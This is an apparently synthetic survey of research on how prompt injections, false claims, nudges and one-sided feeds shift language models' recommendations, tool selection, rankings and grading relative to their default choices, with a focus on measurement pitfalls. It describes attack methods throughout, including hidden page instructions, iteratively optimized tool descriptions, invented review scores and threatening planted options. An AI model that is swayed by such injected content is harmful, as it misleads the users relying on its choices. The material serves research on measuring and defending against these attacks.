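# How adversarial inputs shift the choices of language models relative to their default outputs

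## Default choices, injected content and how a shift is measured

An adversarial input is text or an image that someone puts in a language model's input in order to change what the model does. Much research on such inputs is about wordings that get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. Other adversarial inputs are meant to change which option the model chooses. People now let language models recommend products, decide which software tool to call, weigh policies and answer multiple-choice questions, and a seller, a tool maker or a saboteur may want the model to pick a particular option. The model already leans toward some option before anyone tampers with its input. If a shopping assistant would have recommended the seller's brand anyway, an observer who never checked its default choice could wrongly conclude that it had been manipulated.

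### From probabilities to a pick

A language model is a neural network that reads a text and computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. When it is given a question with four lettered options and asked for a letter, the probabilities of the four letters amount to a distribution over the options. The software around the model then selects one answer from that distribution. It can take the most probable option, which engineers call greedy decoding or temperature 0, or it can draw an option at random in proportion to the probabilities (temperature 1).

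An attack's measured effect can depend on whether answers are greedy or sampled. If a model gives A a probability of 52% and B 48%, an input that moves 5 points from A to B flips every greedy answer to B but lowers the sampled rate of A by only 5 points. If A instead drops from 95% to 60%, its sampled rate falls by 35 points but the greedy answer stays the same. Wu and Lim (2026), in *Decision Hijacking*, measured both the shift in probability and the selected action in Jev, a decision model that writes no text and returns a probability for each action on a fixed list. Across 510 cases in which a tool's output carried a malicious request, the probability of the attacker's action rose by an average of 4.3 percentage points, but Jev selected that action in only nine cases (1.8%).

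Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the researcher has no single set of four probabilities to read off and instead repeats the question and counts the answers. Repetition is wise even with greedy decoding. *ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a study of how agents select tools, reports random variation at temperature 0.

### The default and where it comes from

A model's default, or baseline choice, is its distribution over the options when the injected content is absent and everything else is the same. Its modal choice is the option it picks most often in that condition.

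A model's default choice can change with small details of the input. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) gave three commercial models lists of ten skincare products, one from a known brand and nine from invented ones. When the specifications were identical, the models chose the known brand in all 670 trials. In a further experiment, the models chose an invented brand 64 to 80% of the time when it had a slight edge in rating, price, reviews or ingredients. This change came from the product details and involved no attack, so researchers have to measure the default separately for each combination of model and exact input.

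A model's default choice is not necessarily the correct one. *OI-Bench* (Liou, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 3,000 multiple-choice questions without injected content, and they averaged 80.4% correct. About one default answer in five was therefore wrong, so injected content that promotes a wrong option may promote the one the model would have chosen anyway. Some choices, such as between running shoes, have no correct answer. The default can also be unsafe. It was the safe option in all 510 of Wu and Lim's cases, but they had selected the cases for that, and a different model might well favor the harmful action without any attack.

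Most of a model's default choice comes from training. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026) asked 102 models to name a brand in each of 42 product and service categories and then, separately, to recommend some brands and pick one. In 26 categories, the brand they usually picked differed from the one they usually named. For example, they named Nike but recommended Brooks. Parikh then followed three open models through their training stages. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, had already associated the recommended brand with sentences that sound like advice. Preference optimization, a late stage that teaches the model which of two answers is better, raised that brand's share against the better-known one by 11 to 24 points, although the preference data contained almost no brands. In one of the three models, the probabilities shifted at this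 stage but the sampled picks changed only at the next, which again shows that a distribution can shift without changing the answer.

Safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and distrust suspicious text, can also disrupt choices unrelated to harm. Liou and colleagues compared the small model Qwen3-8B with a related model that had further safety training. With no planted option present, the related model answered 63% of the questions correctly, compared with 73% for Qwen3-8B, and chose the right tool 53% of the time, compared with 71%. The size of the effect should not be generalized, because this is only one pair of models and the related model is a specialized guard.

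The order of a list also affects which option a model picks. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) moved the correct answer through positions A to D on the same set of questions. The accuracy of the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, varied by 15 points between its best and worst position, and by 57 when the prompt included five solved examples. GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by 4 and 2 points respectively. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found that models picked early entries more often as the number of candidates grew, and a control with reversed numbering suggested that the main cause was the order of the entries rather than their numbers. When Liou and colleagues moved their planted option from fifth place into one of the first four, the attack's success rate against Qwen3-8B rose from 16% to 41%. Careful experimenters show every list in both orders and average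 the results, because otherwise an apparent preference for a particular option may only be a preference for whichever option comes first.

### Four kinds of injected content

Injected content is text or images that someone other than the user or developer places in the model's input to influence its choice. The target option is the one this content is meant to promote. Injected content can appear in a product page, a review, a search snippet or a tool's description. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind study exposes six traps* describes instructions in page comments and image metadata that human visitors never see. *Cross-Modal Content Optimization for Steering Web Agent Preferences* (2025) covers attacks on agents that process both images and text.

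**Commands** tell the model what to pick, while **persuasion** gives it reasons, true or false, such as an expert's endorsement, an appeal to pity or a clinical trial that never took place. *Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) illustrates the difference with a website that sells airline tickets. The site could plant an instruction telling a purchasing agent to disregard cheaper competitors. It could instead promise a refund that will never come, which is only information but may still lead the agent to buy there. *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)* (2026) similarly divides its 23 techniques for poisoning web sources into directives and claims. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) tests one attack both as orders to the agent and as third-person pseudo-evidence, keeping the user's task and the target the same.

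A **one-sided selection of ordinary evidence** manipulates a model by omission, with no instructions and perhaps no false statements. For example, an agent might read ten genuine reviews left after someone removed every unfavorable one, and each of the ten would pass inspection. Schlichtkrull counts omitting details as an attack by content.

**Planted names and labels** are part of the option itself. For example, *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* (2026) copied 100 skills (packages of instructions that an agent can load for a task), added one sentence to each copy's description, and presented each original beside its copy. The two do the same thing, so once their order is balanced, any systematic preference for the copy comes from the added sentence.

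Real attacks mix these kinds of content. The planted fifth option in *OI-Bench*, for example, is a label that contains a command, often combined with a threat, a reward or an appeal to authority. The distinctions still matter because, as Schlichtkrull argues, a defense that scans for hidden instructions will find none in a false claim or a biased selection. Similarly, if models resist some content because they recognize it as manipulation, they should resist commands much more readily than a slanted set of honest reviews.

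### Direction

Injected content is a with-default push if it targets the option the model already favors, and an against-default push if it targets any other option. The label depends on the model's measured default, so the same sentence can be a with-default push for one model and an against-default push for another. The distinction doesn't apply when the model's default choices are evenly split.

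*Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) labels direction in this way, but uses "default" to mean a value suggested in the prompt. It distinguishes cases where that value agrees with the model's own most common choice from cases where it conflicts. Across seven models in one of its games, the mean net pull toward the suggested value was 0.25 under agreement and 0.58 under conflict. This gap could arise because a model that already makes the suggested choice most of the time can't shift much further toward it. A difference in rates cannot separate that effect from a real difference in influence.

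Determining whether an attack on a given tool went with or against a model's default requires that tool's own selection rate before the attack, which an average across tools can hide. Sneh and colleagues gave agents five interchangeable tools per task and reported an average selection rate of about 20% before their attack. Five shares that sum to 100% average 20% whatever the model prefers, so the figure would be the same for an agent with no preference and for one that always calls the same tool. The paper notes that models do have strong initial preferences.

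A comparison can also mislead if it tests pushes toward the default on one set of questions and pushes against it on another, because the questions differ too. A mirrored pair avoids this problem by using two inputs that are alike except that one pushes toward option A and the other toward option B. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) ran each dilemma three ways: with no cue, with a cue toward A, and with the same cue after swapping the names of the two groups. They also re-ran the version without a cue to measure how far choice rates drift by chance, which averaged 1 to 3 percentage points.

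### Three measures

Write p₀ for the rate at which the model picks the target without the injected content and p₁ for the rate with it.

attack success rate = attacked trials in which the model picks the target ÷ attacked trials counted

percentage-point shift = 100 × (p₁ − p₀)

log-odds shift = ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀))

The attack success rate includes picks of the attacker's target that the model would have made anyway. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of injection detectors, corrects for this by subtracting the rate at which the same model picks the target on clean documents, which gives a shift in percentage points. The log-odds shift is the logarithm of the factor by which the injected content multiplies the odds, the ratio of picks to non-picks. Zero means no change, and a negative number means a backfire, a move away from the target.

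Blandfort and colleagues illustrate the last measure with a hypothetical model that saves the young over the old 60% of the time. A cue favoring the young raises that to 80%, a log-odds shift of 0.98. The mirrored cue favoring the old raises the rate of saving the old from 40% to 45%, a shift of 0.20, so the model is much easier to push toward its default choice than away from it.

Log-odds are infinite at 0% and 100%, so Blandfort and colleagues add 0.5 to each count before dividing. With this correction, the size of a log-odds shift near 0% or 100% depends partly on the number of trials. A target with no picks in 100 trials gets log-odds of −5.3, and one with no picks in 1,000 trials gets −7.6, although the observed rate is 0% in both cases.

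An example with invented numbers compares the three. A model answers 100 questions, once without injected content and once with it, and the target for each question is a particular wrong answer.

| Without the content | Then right | Then target | Then another wrong answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 40 | 28 | 2 | 70 |
| Target | 4 | 15 | 1 | 20 |
| Another wrong answer | 3 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
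| Total | 47 | 45 | 8 | 100 |

The model picked the target 20 times in 100 without the injected content and 45 times in 100 with it. The attack success rate over all trials is 45%. The shift is +25 percentage points, give or take about 10 at this sample size. The odds rose from 20/80 to 45/55, a factor of 3.3, and the log-odds shift is 1.19.

### Which trials count

Of the 70 questions that the model first got right, it moved to the target on 28, so the attack success rate is 40%. *OI-Bench* instead counts an attack as successful whenever a correct answer turns wrong, whether or not the model picks the planted option. By that rule, the same table has 30 successes, or 43% of the 70. All of these figures are correct, but they are not interchangeable.

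Counting only initially correct answers misses any that change from wrong to right, though the restriction seems fair because it leaves out cases where the attacker had nothing to do. In *OI-Bench*, planted options that appealed to authority had an attack success rate of about 5% against Claude Haiku 4.5, while the model's accuracy rose from 80% to 87%. Both can hold only if 11 or 12 questions in every 100 went from wrong to right, which is more than the number counted as successful attacks. The cause is hard to find because the attack adds a fifth option to the original four, so the effect of having an extra option is mixed with the effect of its text. Adding a harmless fifth option to the comparison condition would separate the two effects.

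When answers are sampled, the restriction to questions the model first got right can also make random variation look like an effect of the attack. Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability 0.7 and the target with probability 0.2 on every question. If it is asked every question twice, with no injected content either time, it will pick the target the second time on about 20% of the questions it first got right. An attack success rate would count all of these as successful attacks. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found a similar return to usual answers in real models. Its experiments keep a model's earlier answer in the conversation and add a line of pressure. When the earlier answer was one that the model seldom gives, nine of ten models moved back toward their usual answer by 33 to 77 percentage points, almost regardless of what the line said. The remedy is a control that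 repeats the second question without the pressure and uses the same selection of trials.

Other choices of denominator also change the figure. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (2026) leaves out abstentions, so 40 wrong verdicts, 40 right ones and 20 abstentions give a rate of 50% rather than 40%. Studies of jailbreaks, which try to get forbidden output, often count a goal as a success if any of several attempts works. According to *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), independent attempts that each succeed with probability p have a 1 − (1 − p)^K chance of at least one success in K tries, so a 1% success rate per try becomes 60% over 90 tries. Sneh and colleagues report the best selection rate that a tool reached over ten rounds of rewriting, which also favors the attacker, but less strongly. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) concludes that success rates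 from different studies often estimate different things, so a ranking of attacks or models across papers deserves little trust unless the counting rules match.

The success rate is the weakest of the three measures for questions about direction because it ignores the default. The changes in percentage points and in log-odds both account for the default, but they can disagree. A push of 1.19 in log-odds adds 25 points to a target that starts at 20% and about 3 points to one that starts at 95%. Pushes toward the default can therefore look small in percentage points even if the content shifts the log-odds just as much. Experiments are needed to determine whether the same content produces the same log-odds shift at every default.

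## How far injected content moves choices of products, tools and answers

Most experiments on injected content measure only how often a model picks the target with and without the content in its input. The reported effects range from no change to success in every trial, depending on the model, the task and the kind of content.

### Products on web pages

The best-known early figures describe the AI search engines of 2024 and are now out of date. In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2025) put up 50 web pages for invented cameras, books and news stories, hid instructions to the model on some of them, and asked Bing Copilot and Perplexity for recommendations. Bing Copilot recommended an invented camera 34.0% of the time when its page carried no attack and 59.4% when it did, a shift of 25 percentage points or 1.04 in log-odds.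 Copilot could recommend several cameras in one answer, so an invented camera could gain without displacing real ones. The recommendation rate for real cameras from Nikon or Fujifilm stayed at 57.9%.

In another test, which used two invented cameras, Copilot always recommended both when there was no attack. After the attack, it recommended the attacker's camera 2.5 times as often as the other one. The attacker's camera already had a 100% recommendation rate, so the attack could only favor it by making Copilot recommend the other camera less often. A study that recorded only the rate for the attacker's camera would have missed this effect.

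The pages ranked too low to turn up in ordinary searches, so the researchers told the search engine to look at their site, which few real shoppers would do. They also tested a page that does rank highly, their laboratory's GitHub page. Three models on Perplexity repeated the planted claim in all 23 runs in which they read that page. The effect weakened when several sellers attacked at once, with Claude 3 Opus often refusing to recommend anything. Microsoft added protections to Copilot after the researchers disclosed the problem in March 2024.

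*SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)* provides newer figures for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The experimenters asked each model for ranked lists, such as the top five restaurants in a large city or the top three operators of a wildlife tour, and saved the web pages the model found. They then edited one saved page to promote a chosen business and gave the model all the pages again in the same order. An attacking model wrote the edits and revised them up to 20 times based on where the business ranked.

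The business reached first place in 62 of 124 such trials. This figure favors the attacker because it counts the best of 20 attempts, but chance doesn't explain it, since the business never came first in 160 runs with the unedited pages. The experimenters also ran each of the 62 winning edits ten more times in fresh sessions, and the business came first in 94% of these runs on Haiku and 58% on Sonnet. These rates are a better guide to how often a finished attack works.

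The overall rate of 50% is less reliable than it would normally be with 124 trials, because the trials cover only four questions, each put to two models. Success varied from 26% to 100% across the eight combinations of question and model. For two of the questions, the experimenters used only techniques that had already worked on the other two. In the 92 trials that covered all 23 techniques, the business reached first place 43% of the time.

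### Tools

An agent that can call outside tools usually sees each tool's name, description and parameters. Nestaas and colleagues found in 2024 that changing a news plugin's description could make the plugin up to 7.2 times as likely to be called as its competitors. Claude 3 Opus normally called a neutral plugin that drew on many news providers, but a single attacking plugin overrode that default.

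Sneh and colleagues tested tool selection more systematically, with ten tasks such as weather forecasts and email validation, five real tools per task, and 100 user requests for each tool. They made each of the 50 tools the target in turn. An attacking model rewrote the target's name and description over ten rounds, using the selection rate from each round as feedback. For comparison, the researchers added a fixed passage of praise to the original description. The table shows the target's average selection rate in percent.

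| Model | Original text | Best of ten rewrites | Fixed praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 20.2 | 81.6 | 68.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 19.0 | 73.6 | 76.4 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 19.9 | 50.7 | 89.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 18.9 | 48.7 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.9 | 45.9 | 61.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8 | 34.0 | 38.1 |

The first column is close to 20% because each task has five tools. The second column is somewhat too high, because the best of ten noisy measurements tends to exceed the true rate. With 100 requests and a true rate of 20%, this could raise the figure by up to about 6 points even if none of the rewrites had any effect. That matters for Llama's gain of 14 points but hardly for DeepSeek's gain of 61. The fixed praise was not selected this way, and it still beat the rewrites on five of the six models.

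The paper also plots every tool before and after the attack. The axes show the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far the model's actual choices are from an ideal in which it always calls the target. The ideal puts everything on one tool, so the divergence D depends only on that tool's share of the calls, q:

D = 1 + ½ [q log₂ q − (1 + q) log₂(1 + q)]

A tool that gets 20% of the calls has a divergence of 0.61, and one that gets 80% has 0.11. Readers can therefore work out each tool's selection rate before and after from the plot, which they can't do from the averages. The rate rose for the great majority of tools, though picking the best of ten rounds would make some rates appear to rise anyway.

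One defense had the agent's own model first paraphrase all the descriptions in neutral language. The fixed praise then raised the target's rate on Grok 3 Mini to only 23% instead of 89%, so the promotional wording was evidently responsible for most of that effect. Paraphrasing reduced the optimized attack less, from 82% to 49% on DeepSeek, possibly because it left the tools' names unchanged. Names also affect selection, since in a separate test two identical tools whose names differed only in a final digit had very different selection rates.

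### Answers and judgments

In multiple-choice questions, unlike in shopping, the model usually has a good reason for its default choice. Liou and colleagues varied the text of their planted fifth option in 16 ways, which gave 48,000 attacked questions for each of the twelve models. They ran the same test with four of the models on two practical tasks, choosing among ten tools for each of 995 requests and judging which response was better in each of 1,316 pairs. Without the planted option, these four models chose the right tool 75% of the time and the better response 70% of the time.

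The first number in each table cell is the benchmark's attack success rate, which counts correct answers that turned wrong. The second is the share of all attacked trials in which the model picked the planted option. Both are average percentages.

| Planted text | Questions | Tool choice | Judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal to authority or sources | 9 / 6 | 5 / 4 | 10 / 2 |
| Promise of a reward | 13 / 9 | 10 / 8 | 13 / 5 |
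| Threat | 20 / 17 | 16 / 15 | 18 / 9 |
| Other instructions and tricks | 14 / 10 | 9 / 8 | 13 / 4 |

The gap between how often the model's choice changed and how often it picked the planted entry is widest for judging. Threats changed 10% of Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts from right to wrong, but the model picked the planted entry in only 1% of trials. For most of the changed verdicts, the model must have picked the other genuine response or not followed the required format. Some of the changes may be due to the extra entry rather than the threat.

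Individual models also differed greatly from the average. The most disruptive text, which ordered the model to disregard the question and threatened a penalty, reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 88% to 1.5% and GPT-5's from 89% to 62%, while Grok 4.1's rose from 78% to 84%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of the highest scores before the attack, so accuracy on the ordinary questions was a poor guide to resistance. Simply asking models to choose the planted option turned only about 6% of correct answers wrong on average.

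Warning the model did not reliably help. Liou and colleagues chose a warning that had slightly reduced the attack success rate in a pilot with Qwen3-8B, but on a later set of questions the rate rose from 18% to 31% with the warning. Further training on examples of good and bad responses lowered the rate to about 15%.

Search systems use language models to rank passages by relevance to a query. Qian, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *The Ranking Blind Spot*, showed models two passages, recorded which one each model chose as more relevant, then planted instructions in the other and asked again. One version of the attack replaced the task with a different one, and the other kept the task but redefined relevance. With 4,096 pairs per test, the first version made GPT-4.1-mini switch to the attacked passage in 98% of pairs and Qwen3-8B in 91%. The second version made GPT-4.1-mini switch in 100% of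 pairs and Qwen3-8B in 27%.

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, repeated these tests and mostly got similar results, with average differences of two to three points for pairs. However, the success rate for Qwen3-8B fell from 27% to 8%, probably because of small differences in the computing setup. A single success rate can therefore fail to replicate even when it is based on thousands of trials.

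Larger models were generally easier to hijack in both studies. Yin and colleagues found the clearest trend in Google's Gemma 3 family, where the average attack success rate rose from 8% for the 1-billion-parameter model to 35% for the 4-billion-parameter one. On pairs, the 12-billion-parameter model switched more than 90% of the time. This is probably because larger models follow instructions better, including planted ones. Flan-T5, an older kind of model that processes the whole input in both directions before writing, switched only about 3% of the time when picking from two or four passages.

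Yin and colleagues also measured how much the attacks worsened the results of a complete search. They used nDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that is high when the most relevant passages are at the top of the first ten results. Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.73 without an attack and between 0.07 and 0.30 with one. A keyword search without any language model scored 0.51. This was a worst case because they planted instructions in every irrelevant candidate passage, while on the real web only some pages would carry an attack.

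### Claims and nudges that command nothing

Much of the injected content so far consists of commands, but content without commands worked better in several experiments. In *SIREN*, some techniques put a command in the visible text of a page, and others put a claim there, such as an editorial judgment or a ready-made ranking. The claims brought the business to first place in 10 of 12 trials, and the commands did so in 2 of 12.

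The difference between claims and commands was especially large for Sonnet 5. On a scale where 0 means no gain and 1 means a rise from outside the list to first or second place, claims in visible text moved the business by 0.92 on average and commands by 0.04. Sonnet sometimes identified a command as an embedded instruction and named the page it came from, but neither model consistently recognized false claims as manipulation.

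In one trial, the attacking model promoted a tour operator that Sonnet 5 had left off its list. Broad praise earned the operator only an honorable mention. The attacker then invented a review score and review count in the style of those the pages gave for competitors. The operator rose to second place, and Sonnet attributed the claim to the business. When the attacker repeated the claim in many links, the operator dropped off the list again. With fewer repetitions, it came first, and Sonnet presented the invented figures as fact.

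The content of a claim also matters. Nestaas and colleagues found that mild self-praise in a plugin's description did not sway 2024 models, but wildly exaggerated claims about the plugin or its rivals did. Sneh and colleagues used fixed praise that was much milder than those exaggerated claims, and it had large effects on 2025 models. However, their text also recommended calling the tool whenever possible, so it was partly a command.

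A nudge is a change in how options appear that leaves all of them available, such as a best-seller badge or a recommended setting. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) built ABxLab, software that alters web pages just before an agent reads them, and used it to test 17 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in an online shop. The agent opened the pages of two similar products and put one in the cart. The researchers added one of ten short cues to the first page, to the second or to neither. The cues included expert endorsements, popularity claims, limited availability and free shipping. Two of the cues were unfavorable, such as a notice that a newer version exists.

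With 50 pairs of products, this made 1,500 decisions per model. The researchers repeated the experiment with pairs that had equal ratings, then again after altering the pages so that the prices matched too. This separates the effect of a cue from that of a better rating or a lower price, which are often good reasons to choose a product. All the experiments totaled more than 80,000 trials.

Thirty people together made the same 1,500 choices. A cue changed their probability of choosing a product by 9.9 percentage points on average, a lower price by 9.4, a higher rating by 5 and the order of viewing by 4. The effects on the agents were often three to ten times as large, and the largest exceeded 90 points. Some of this sensitivity is reasonable. An agent that knows nothing else about the user's wishes might as well always choose the cheaper of two equally rated products, which makes the measured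 effect of price very large. A large response to the order in which the agent opened two pages is harder to justify.

*AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, 2026) reports a similar difference between models and people in another task, where participants can pay to uncover information before they choose. The experiment tested preselected options, suggestions, highlighted information, and nudges that a mathematical model of human choice had identified as the most helpful. Cues that barely shifted people's choices had larger effects on the language models, whose payoffs improved in some cases and worsened in others. Asking the models to reason step by step did not reliably make them less sensitive to the nudges. Some newer reasoning models came closer to human sensitivity, but they did so inconsistently and used a lot of computation.

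These two studies show that a model's choices can shift substantially without commands or false statements. Giving a model only genuine evidence that favors one side is a similar kind of influence. The studies compare the effects of nudges on models and people but don't test commands, so they cannot establish that nudges move models more than commands do.

### Frontier models in 2026

Plain hidden commands are now much less effective against the strongest models. In *This is an Excellent Paper*, a Wharton School report, Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) had models grade 72 student papers and 72 longer research papers on a scale from 0 to 10. The models graded every paper without an injection and with six injections, which were short or long instructions to award full marks, placed at the beginning, middle or end. The researchers repeated each combination ten times, for roughly 40,000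 gradings in all. They designed the grading scale so that ordinary scores would fall near the middle, leaving room for an increase.

Across Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, the injections raised grades by an average of 2.6 percentage points, or about a quarter of a point out of ten. Claude Opus 4.5's grades hardly changed in any condition. Only Gemini 3 Pro's grades rose substantially, by more than 10 percentage points when the long instruction was at the beginning or in the middle of a research paper. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, raised its grades by nearly 20 percentage points on average.

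The models seldom mentioned the injections they resisted. The three frontier models pointed one out in 1.4% of gradings, and Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant, in 0.1%. A model may notice an instruction without mentioning it, so these figures cannot show whether resistance comes from recognizing manipulation or from giving the text no weight.

The Wharton result seems to conflict with the ranker studies, in which the more capable models were easier to manipulate. The two are hard to compare directly because the rankers were mostly open models from 2024 and 2025 and compared passages, whereas the Wharton models graded one paper at a time. Developers may also have trained the newer models to ignore instructions in documents, but none of these studies tests this.

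The Wharton study tested two simple commands without refining them, so its result does not show that frontier models are hard to steer in general. In *SIREN*'s trials with all 23 techniques, Sonnet 5 did not put the business first after any of the 46 initial attempts. Stopping there would have made the model look immune, but with up to 20 attempts per trial, the attacker succeeded in 12 of the 46. Edits that had worked on Haiku 4.5 carried over poorly to Sonnet. For one question, they put the business first in every rerun on Haiku but in only 18% of runs on Sonnet. Edits developed against Sonnet worked on both models.

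The evidence as of late 2026 suggests that a crude order hidden in a document often fails against a frontier model, but a plausible false claim, adjusted to the model's responses, can still change its recommendation. The evidence about false claims is thinner because it comes from one company's models and four questions. Newer versions of the models in the Wharton study have also come out since April, so its figures describe the frontier of early 2026.

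### Pushes toward a single target

Almost none of these experiments can show whether it is easier to push a model toward its default choice or away from it, because in most of them the way the experimenters picked the target ruled out one direction. *SIREN* promoted businesses that were missing from the model's original list in seven of its eight combinations of question and model, and the business in last place in the other. In their tests with two or four passages, Qian and colleagues and Yin and colleagues planted instructions only in passages that the model had not chosen. The high success rates of these pushes away from the default show that it can be overturned, but there are no pushes toward it for comparison. Yin and colleagues also tested a complete search, in which they planted instructions in irrelevant passages regardless of how the model had ranked them, but they measured only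 the overall loss of quality.

In *OI-Bench*, the planted option doesn't exist until the attack adds it, so there is no default rate from which to calculate a log-odds shift. The Wharton injections all asked for higher grades. The researchers could also have planted a matching request for the lowest grade to test whether a model that tends to grade generously is easier to push up than down.

Sneh and colleagues come closer, because they promoted every tool in turn, including those that the model already favored. Tools that are already chosen often have less room to gain, so they tried to correct for this by dividing each tool's gain by the largest gain it could have made. On this measure, a rise from 20% to 60% and a rise from 80% to 90% get the same score, because each is half of the possible gain. In log-odds, however, the first shift is 1.79 and the second is 0.81. Whether the attack works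 equally well on favored and neglected tools therefore depends on which scale is used, and the best-of-ten selection distorts the comparison further.

ABxLab has the most suitable design of the group. Cherep and colleagues attached the same cue to each product of a pair in turn and also ran every pair without a cue. One could use the runs without a cue to identify the product the agent prefers, then compare the cue's effect on that product with its effect on the other. The headline figures average over both products, so they don't show these effects separately.

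## An experiment on one-sided feeds and its withdrawn claim about direction

An agent may read dozens of posts, search results or emails before it makes a decision, and other software has usually chosen them. In May, *Adversarial Feeds Steer LLM Agent Decisions Against Their Defaults* (Usman, 2026) reported that this selection can steer the decision. Usman also claimed that direction mattered: a one-sided feed could tip a decision the model was unsure about, but not one it already favored. In October, after peer review, Usman published a revised version with better controls and a new title, and withdrew the claim about direction.

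### The May 2026 version

The experiment imitated an agent that scrolls through a social feed and then makes a decision. The agent read posts over ten turns and then answered a question. Usman held the model, its persona, the topic and the question constant, and varied only which posts appeared and in what order. An attacker who controls the ranker, the software that fills the feed, could make these changes without access to the prompt.

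Four open models (Meta's Llama 3.2, Google's Gemma 4 and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5) made 2,785 decisions in total. Usman sorted the results into three patterns. In "adversarial capitulation", the model went along with the feed. In "default saturation", it gave nearly the same answer whatever it had read. The third was the asymmetry between uncertain and favored decisions. Llama and Gemma shifted, while both Qwen models stayed at their defaults.

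In the clearest cases, the feed raised the rate of a choice from 5% to 100%. The smallest p-value was 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ on Fisher's exact test, which computes how often chance alone would produce a difference at least that large. A change from 1 run in 20 to 20 runs in 20 gives this value, so the result probably came from about 40 runs. That is enough to rule out chance, even for the best of many comparisons. The shift is 6.3 in log-odds, with 0.5 added to each count, compared with about 1 for the hidden instructions that Nestaas and colleagues tested on Bing Copilot.

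In further tests, the shift grew with the share of one-sided posts, starting at about two in five. It also appeared when a different model wrote the posts, so it did not depend on one writer's style, and in decisions about security, such as whether to remove an approval step before new software goes live. Two defenses, balancing the feed and telling the agent about the ranking, seemed to reduce the effect somewhat. The one-sided feed did not shift a frontier model from its default.

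The 5% figure is hard to reconcile with the model being uncertain. Picking an option only 5% of the time looks like a firm preference against it. A feed that raised the rate to 100% would then have overturned a strong default, which should not happen if the asymmetry holds. Calling the model uncertain would make sense if the 5% came from runs with an opposing feed and the model was evenly split without any feed. Only runs without a feed could settle this, and the May experiments included none.

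They also lacked a matched pool of posts. Posts for one side may be longer, blunter or more repetitive than posts for the other, and the agent may respond to those differences instead of to the balance of opinion. Having another model write the posts does not solve this, because that model could also write stronger posts for one side.

### Selecting evidence and ordering it

A ranker can influence an agent by choosing which items it reads or the order in which it reads them. The May experiments varied both, so either could have caused a shift. The October version of *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context* (Usman, 2026) separated the two. Usman added the new controls after an assessment by reviewers for a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and wrote down the plan before running them.

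The posts now came from a single pool about remote work. Usman matched the two sides on topic, length, strength of opinion, rhetorical intensity and the model that wrote them, and allowed no duplicates. In one comparison, the agent read posts selected to favor either office work or remote work. In another, it read the same posts in a different order. Each condition had 50 paired runs.

Selecting which posts the model saw shifted the answers of Llama 3.2-3B, a small model with 3 billion parameters, by an average of −0.68. The scale has three options, office-centric, hybrid and remote-centric, each one point apart. A negative number means the answers leaned toward the side the posts favored. An average of −0.68 could mean that 34 of the 50 pairs differed by one step, or that 17 differed by two. Reordering the same posts had no detectable effect.

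The null result for order is weak evidence that real rankers don't shift an agent's choices. It applies when the agent reads every item, but most feeds and search results hold far more than an agent will read, so moving a document from 5th to 500th place effectively removes it. The result also covers only the order of the evidence. Li and colleagues found that the order of the answer options matters considerably for small models.

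Gemma 4 gave the same answer in all 300 of its runs. Its answers had shifted in the May experiments, so a model that doesn't shift in one experiment may shift in another. The posts changed between the experiments, but other details may have changed too, so the cause is unclear.

Gemma could also have given three hundred identical answers if its probability for that choice was only 90%. Usman ran the open models with a top-p cutoff of 0.9, which keeps only the most probable tokens that together reach 90%. When one option alone has at least 90%, the software discards the others and picks that option every time. A feed could therefore have lowered Gemma's probability from 99% to 91% without changing any answer. The experiment shows that neither feed changed Gemma's decision, but it doesn't rule out that the feeds influenced the model.

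### Why Usman dropped the claim about direction

Usman retested the asymmetry with the new controls and got a p-value of .079, above the usual threshold of .05. This value includes Holm's correction, which reduces the chance of false positives when a researcher runs several tests. The result is weak evidence for an asymmetry, but it does not show that pushes in both directions work equally well. Usman describes a rule about default direction as unconfirmed rather than refuted.

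The claim about direction could not be tested on models with a fixed default, because a feed favoring that default cannot raise its rate any further. Only a feed against the default could show an effect, and Gemma's choices did not change under that feed either.

Llama's choices did shift, but Usman doesn't report what it chose when it had read no evidence, so we can't tell how much each feed contributed to the contrast of −0.68. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Llama's average score was 0.60 after the office posts and 1.28 after the remote posts, which gives the same contrast. If its default was 0.94, each feed moved it by 0.34, regardless of direction. If its default was 0.60, only the remote posts moved it.

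The posts may also differ in how persuasive they are. Usman matched their measurable features, but no human readers checked that the arguments for office work were as persuasive as those for remote work. If the remote-work posts were more persuasive, they would move a model further, and a researcher could mistake this for an effect of the model's default. One of the tested models also wrote the posts, and its own arguments may have moved it unusually far.

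Usman has released every retained record, including decisions that seven other open models made without evidence, so anyone could calculate how far each feed moved each model from its default. The published results combine the two feeds into one contrast, which was the right choice for the study's new purpose of finding which agents are easy to steer.

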